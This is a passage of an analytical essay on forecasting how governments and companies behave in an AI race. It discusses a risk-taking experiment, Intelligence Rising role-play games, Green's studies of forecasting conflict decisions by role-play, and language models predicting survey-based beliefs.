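| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival | Both Unsafe | Game | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
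| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 | Deadlock | 64.0% |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 | Stag Hunt | 55.8% |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 | Stag Hunt | 56.4% |

Even the two Stag Hunts differ greatly. With a maximum of 60%, a player should choose Safe only if at least 68% confident that the rival will too. With a maximum of 90%, 3% confidence is enough. Yet participants chose Unsafe equally often in both groups.

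The real participants could change their choice between rounds, which complicates the comparison. Even with a maximum of 90%, a player who chose Unsafe once in nine rounds, against a rival who never did, would expect 99 points instead of 59. But that only justifies choosing Unsafe once, and participants chose it more than half the time.

The gap between the 10% group and the others is also weaker evidence than it looks. Fernández Domingos and Han added that group after seeing how the first participants behaved. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group, compared with 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group. After the researchers adjusted for nationality and other differences, neither the maximum risk nor participants' appetite for risk significantly predicted choices after the first round. The researchers had measured appetite for risk beforehand by offering participants a choice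 of six gambles.

The rival's last move mattered much more. The odds of an Unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high after the rival chose Unsafe, which would raise a 50% chance to about 70%.

The evidence about falling behind is less clear than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, the odds of an Unsafe choice were about a third higher for each step a participant was further behind. This result was barely significant, and was no longer significant when the analysis excluded participants' first choices. Among participants who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates are reversed, with those further ahead slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. Fernández Domingos and Han planned none of these analyses in advance and warn against interpreting them as cause and effect.

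The rules also encouraged players who had fallen behind to be reckless. Because only winners could suffer a setback, a player with no hope of catching up could earn an extra 1.4 points a round at no risk. In a real AI race, however, a company far behind could still cause a catastrophe, and its owners would suffer from it.

If governments behave like these participants, knowing what Beijing thinks American laboratories have just done would be more useful than a precise estimate of how likely Beijing thinks a catastrophe is. Second-order beliefs would matter too, since a government that expects its rival to cut corners may cut them first. But governments might respond more strongly to the danger than people playing for £2, particularly if a disaster would ruin both sides, whereas a setback in the experiment hurt only the winner.

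The experiment also doesn't show that beliefs about risk have little effect on behavior. Fernández Domingos and Han told participants the odds but didn't ask for their own estimates. Some participants who read "90%" and some who read "60%" may have acted on much the same vague feeling that things could go wrong, rather than on the number they were given.

### Forty-three games of Intelligence Rising

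Intelligence Rising is a role-play exercise in which teams represent the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, which they describe in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024). Five of the games were at effective altruism conferences and had 20 to 60 players each. The others usually had 8 to 12. The players included staff of AI companies, insurers and think tanks, as well as students. In at least 39 games, some players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

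A turn represents two years. Each team takes up to two policy actions and allocates its research effort, and it can keep its actions or its allocation secret. A facilitator decides what happens, sometimes by rolling dice. The teams are racing towards AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did, and a dice roll usually helps determine whether that AI is safe.

Several teams often reached the goal on the same final turn. Companies usually sided with their own governments, and in quite a few games the side that was behind launched an attack to stop the leader. Companies spent a lot of time telling governments that safety was important, but neglected it themselves. The few agreements to slow down or develop AI jointly often broke down because one of the parties cheated.

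No team that was ready to deploy the most advanced AI delayed because of safety concerns, although the facilitators offered that choice in almost every game. Some players agreed to pause earlier, and those games tended to end better.

Secrecy contributed to many of the bad endings. Teams regularly stole each other's AI models and research, so a team that thought it was ahead could find on the last turn that a rival had used its work to catch up. Some teams signed a treaty and secretly continued the research it banned. Teams also kept safety research to themselves, sometimes because publishing it might have revealed how capable their systems were. As a result, some teams reached the end of the race knowing much less than others about how to make their systems safe.

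Openness had dangers too. When all research was public, the companies almost always raced. A team that learned from published research or spying that its rival was about to succeed might attack before that happened. This resembles the model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in which knowing that a rival is close can make a race more dangerous. But to the facilitators, a military buildup seemed less destabilising than a cyber buildup, possibly because the other teams could see it.

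The facilitators could compare each team's public promises with its secret moves, which analysts can rarely do with governments. In some games with a treaty, they privately asked every party whether it was complying, and usually at least one team with significant research resources was not. A promise to slow down was therefore poor evidence of what a team intended.

We can't infer from these patterns how often real governments would cheat or attack. The game gives each team conditions for victory, which encourages players to try to win. The facilitators also designed the game and judged the players' moves, and they based the paper on their own recollections, with written reports for only 17 of the 43 games. They had no comparison games in which, say, secrecy was impossible, so they couldn't isolate its effect.

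The games also show how players imagine the actors, which may not be how the actors think. Teams playing the Chinese government took safety at least as seriously as those playing the American government. But the players came mainly from Europe and the United States, and none of the in-person games took place in China. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that even American players struggled to switch from playing a Democratic president to playing a Republican one, so the players' portrayals of Xi are presumably no more reliable.

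The games also did not show what the players themselves believed about the danger. Many were worried about AI before the games began, yet their teams deployed it anyway, so an observer who inferred their beliefs from their actions would have concluded that they thought it was safe.

### Acting out real conflicts

Role-play can also be used to predict a real decision. When New Zealand broke up its state electricity generator in 1999, the rival company Contact Energy had its executives play the managers of the new firms. The results were so different from what the executives expected that they ignored them. A manager interviewed for *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) said the exercise turned out to be right, "to our cost".

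Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher, tested whether this was more than luck. He gave people disguised descriptions of real conflicts and asked them to choose the most likely decision from a list. Some students used their judgement alone, and game theorists used whatever methods they liked. Other students took the roles of the people in the conflict and argued until they reached a decision. Green counted each group's decision as one forecast.

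*Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) reports results for eight conflicts, among them a strike by American football players, a corporate takeover, and a dispute between Iraq and Syria. In *Role Thinking* (2011), Green and J. Scott Armstrong, another forecasting researcher, tested the common advice to put yourself in the other side's shoes. They asked people to think about how each party in nine conflicts would see the situation, without acting it out.

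| Method | Forecasts | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing at random | none | 28% |
| Students using their own judgement | 354 | 31% |
| Game theorists | 101 | 31% |
| Students thinking themselves into the roles | 107 | 33% |
| Naval postgraduates thinking themselves into the roles | 101 | 31% |
| Students acting out the roles | 105 | 62% |

Acting out the roles was the only one of these methods that did much better than chance. It also did better than the game theorists in every one of the eight conflicts. If Green took the most common decision among the groups that acted out each conflict, he got seven of the eight right, while the most common answer among game theorists was right for three. (Across the nine conflicts in *Role Thinking*, acting out the roles was right 60% of the time.)

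These results surprised people. Before giving talks on the subject, Green and Armstrong asked 77 academics, managers and others how accurate they expected each method to be. The median guess was 50% for game theorists and 40% for students acting out the roles.

The conflict most like an AI race was the 1975 dispute between Iraq and Syria. Syria had dammed the Euphrates and was filling the reservoir, which cut the flow of water to Iraq. Both countries had massed troops on the border. Nine of the ten groups that acted out the dispute correctly predicted that Syria would release more water. Game theorists' predictions were correct 75% of the time, compared with 51% for students using their own judgement.

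Acting out the roles worked when thinking hard about them did not, likely in part because each move in a conflict depends on the last one. A person who thinks through the dispute alone has to imagine the Iraqi demand, the Syrian reply and the Iraqi reaction to it. In a role-play, other people supply those reactions, including some that the forecaster would not have thought of.

### Objections to the conflict studies

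Eight conflicts is a small number, and Green admits that nobody can show they are typical. He chose conflicts that had enough public information to describe, which may have excluded those that suit game theory. Critics of the first study made this objection, so he added three conflicts of types that game theorists had tried to predict before. The game theorists got 39% of those right, compared with 26% of the earlier ones, but students acting out the roles still got 63%.

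Green also didn't require the game theorists to build a formal model, and he found no evidence that any of them did. Many spent less than 40 minutes on a forecast. So his results show that a game theorist's quick opinion is no better than a student's, but his study didn't test formal models like those researchers have built of an AI race.

Another problem is that Green wrote most of the lists of possible decisions after the conflicts were over. Choosing from four options, one of which is known to be correct, is much easier for a forecaster than having to think of the possibilities. The right option was also sometimes unclear. For three of the eight conflicts, most of the people Green asked to rate the options thought none fully matched what had happened.

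Independent replication would answer some of these doubts. In *Embroiled in a conflict* (2002), Green invited supporters of game theory to repeat the tests and to try other conflicts. Three years later he could find no comparison of the methods except his own and Armstrong's. In Armstrong's tests, reported in *Role Playing* (2001), role-playing was right in 56% of 143 predictions, while experts using their own judgement were right in 16% of 172. But three of Green's conflicts came from Armstrong's earlier research, so the two sets of results overlap. Armstrong also argued, in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment* (2002), that the biases in Green's first study favoured the game theorists. He may be right, but he had long recommended role-playing and later worked with Green.

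A more basic obstacle to using the method on an AI race is that the organisers would have to supply the very beliefs that analysts are trying to find out. Students could act out the Euphrates dispute because a page or two told them what each side wanted and what it could do. A description of the AI race would have to tell the person playing Xi how dangerous Xi thinks superintelligence is and how far ahead he thinks the Americans are. If the organisers guess these beliefs, the role-play can show what would follow from the guess, but not whether it is right.

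Organisers could at least run the exercise with several guesses. If most players representing Xi refused a treaty whether they were told the risk was 2% or 15%, the analysts could worry less about which figure was correct.

Past conflicts are another possible guide. *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts* (Green, 2003) asked experts to list similar cases and used their outcomes to make forecasts. Of these forecasts, 45% were right, which was better than judgement alone but worse than role-play. For an AI race, the experts would first have to agree on which cases are similar, and the wartime race for the atomic bomb suggests very different answers from the spread of electricity.

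### Language models that predict what people believe

Language models may offer a cheaper way to estimate beliefs, and surveys can be used to check their estimates. Powdthavee and Geiger (2026), in *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, had four models predict second-order beliefs (what people think others believe) in 125 countries. A Gallup survey of almost 130,000 people had asked whether they would give 1% of their income to fight climate change, and how many other people they thought would. Worldwide, 69% were willing to give, but people thought only 43% were.

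The models had to predict each country's average answer to the second question. Their average errors, in percentage points, depended on the information they received.

| Model | Country's name only | Name and the share of people willing to give |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.6 | 5.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8.1 | 5.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.0 | 14.9 |

The extra information made two of the models worse, because they overestimated how closely people's guesses about others follow the true share. So a researcher without a survey to check against would not have known whether the information helped.

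To test whether the models had simply remembered the public survey results, Powdthavee and Geiger gave them one country's data under another country's name. The models' errors hardly changed, which suggests that they were working from the data. The best models had therefore learned a real pattern, that people in more generous countries expect more generosity from others. A much simpler method, an ordinary statistical regression on similar data, could also find this pattern and was about as accurate as Claude.

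All four models are well behind the best ones of late 2026, and newer models may make smaller errors. Estimating a leader's private opinion would still be much harder than estimating the average opinion of a country. Claude and Llama did best when they were given data on what people themselves were willing to do, and no survey provides the equivalent for the Chinese leadership. Every model did worse in countries where fewer people use the internet, probably because it had less text to learn from. There is plenty of text about Xi, but his own words are mostly speeches, so a model that imitated him perfectly might only reproduce what he says in public.

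No one could check the result either, since Xi has never given his own estimate. A fairer test would use people who answer surveys, such as the American national security professionals who stated both their estimate of the risk from AI and the risk they would tolerate. Researchers could have a model predict the answers to the next such survey before the results are published.

### Predicting conduct and recovering a probability

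A method can predict what an actor will do without revealing how likely the actor thinks each outcome is. The students who acted out the Euphrates dispute predicted that Syria would release water, but the exercise did not show how likely either government thought a war was.

The race experiment shows that conduct may reveal little about the risk a participant faces. If an observer considers the three maximum risks equally likely and sees a participant choose Unsafe once, the chance that the participant was in the 10% group rises from 33% to only 36%. Knowing the risk also did little to help predict conduct. An observer who knew that one participant had a maximum of 60% and another 90% would have had no reason to expect them to behave differently.

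An analyst who only wants to predict what Beijing will do next month may not need to know how likely Beijing thinks a catastrophe is. That estimate becomes important when conditions change. Suppose that *p\** is 10%, and that one analyst thinks Beijing puts the risk at 3% while another thinks it privately puts the risk at 9%. Both estimates are below *p\**, so both analysts predict that Beijing will race, and it does.

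Washington then offers to share the benefits of AI, which halves what winning is worth to Beijing and lowers *p\** to about 5%. The first analyst still expects Beijing to race, while the second expects it to hold back if it trusts Washington to do the same. Washington can't use their earlier predictions to decide which analyst to believe, because those predictions were equally successful.
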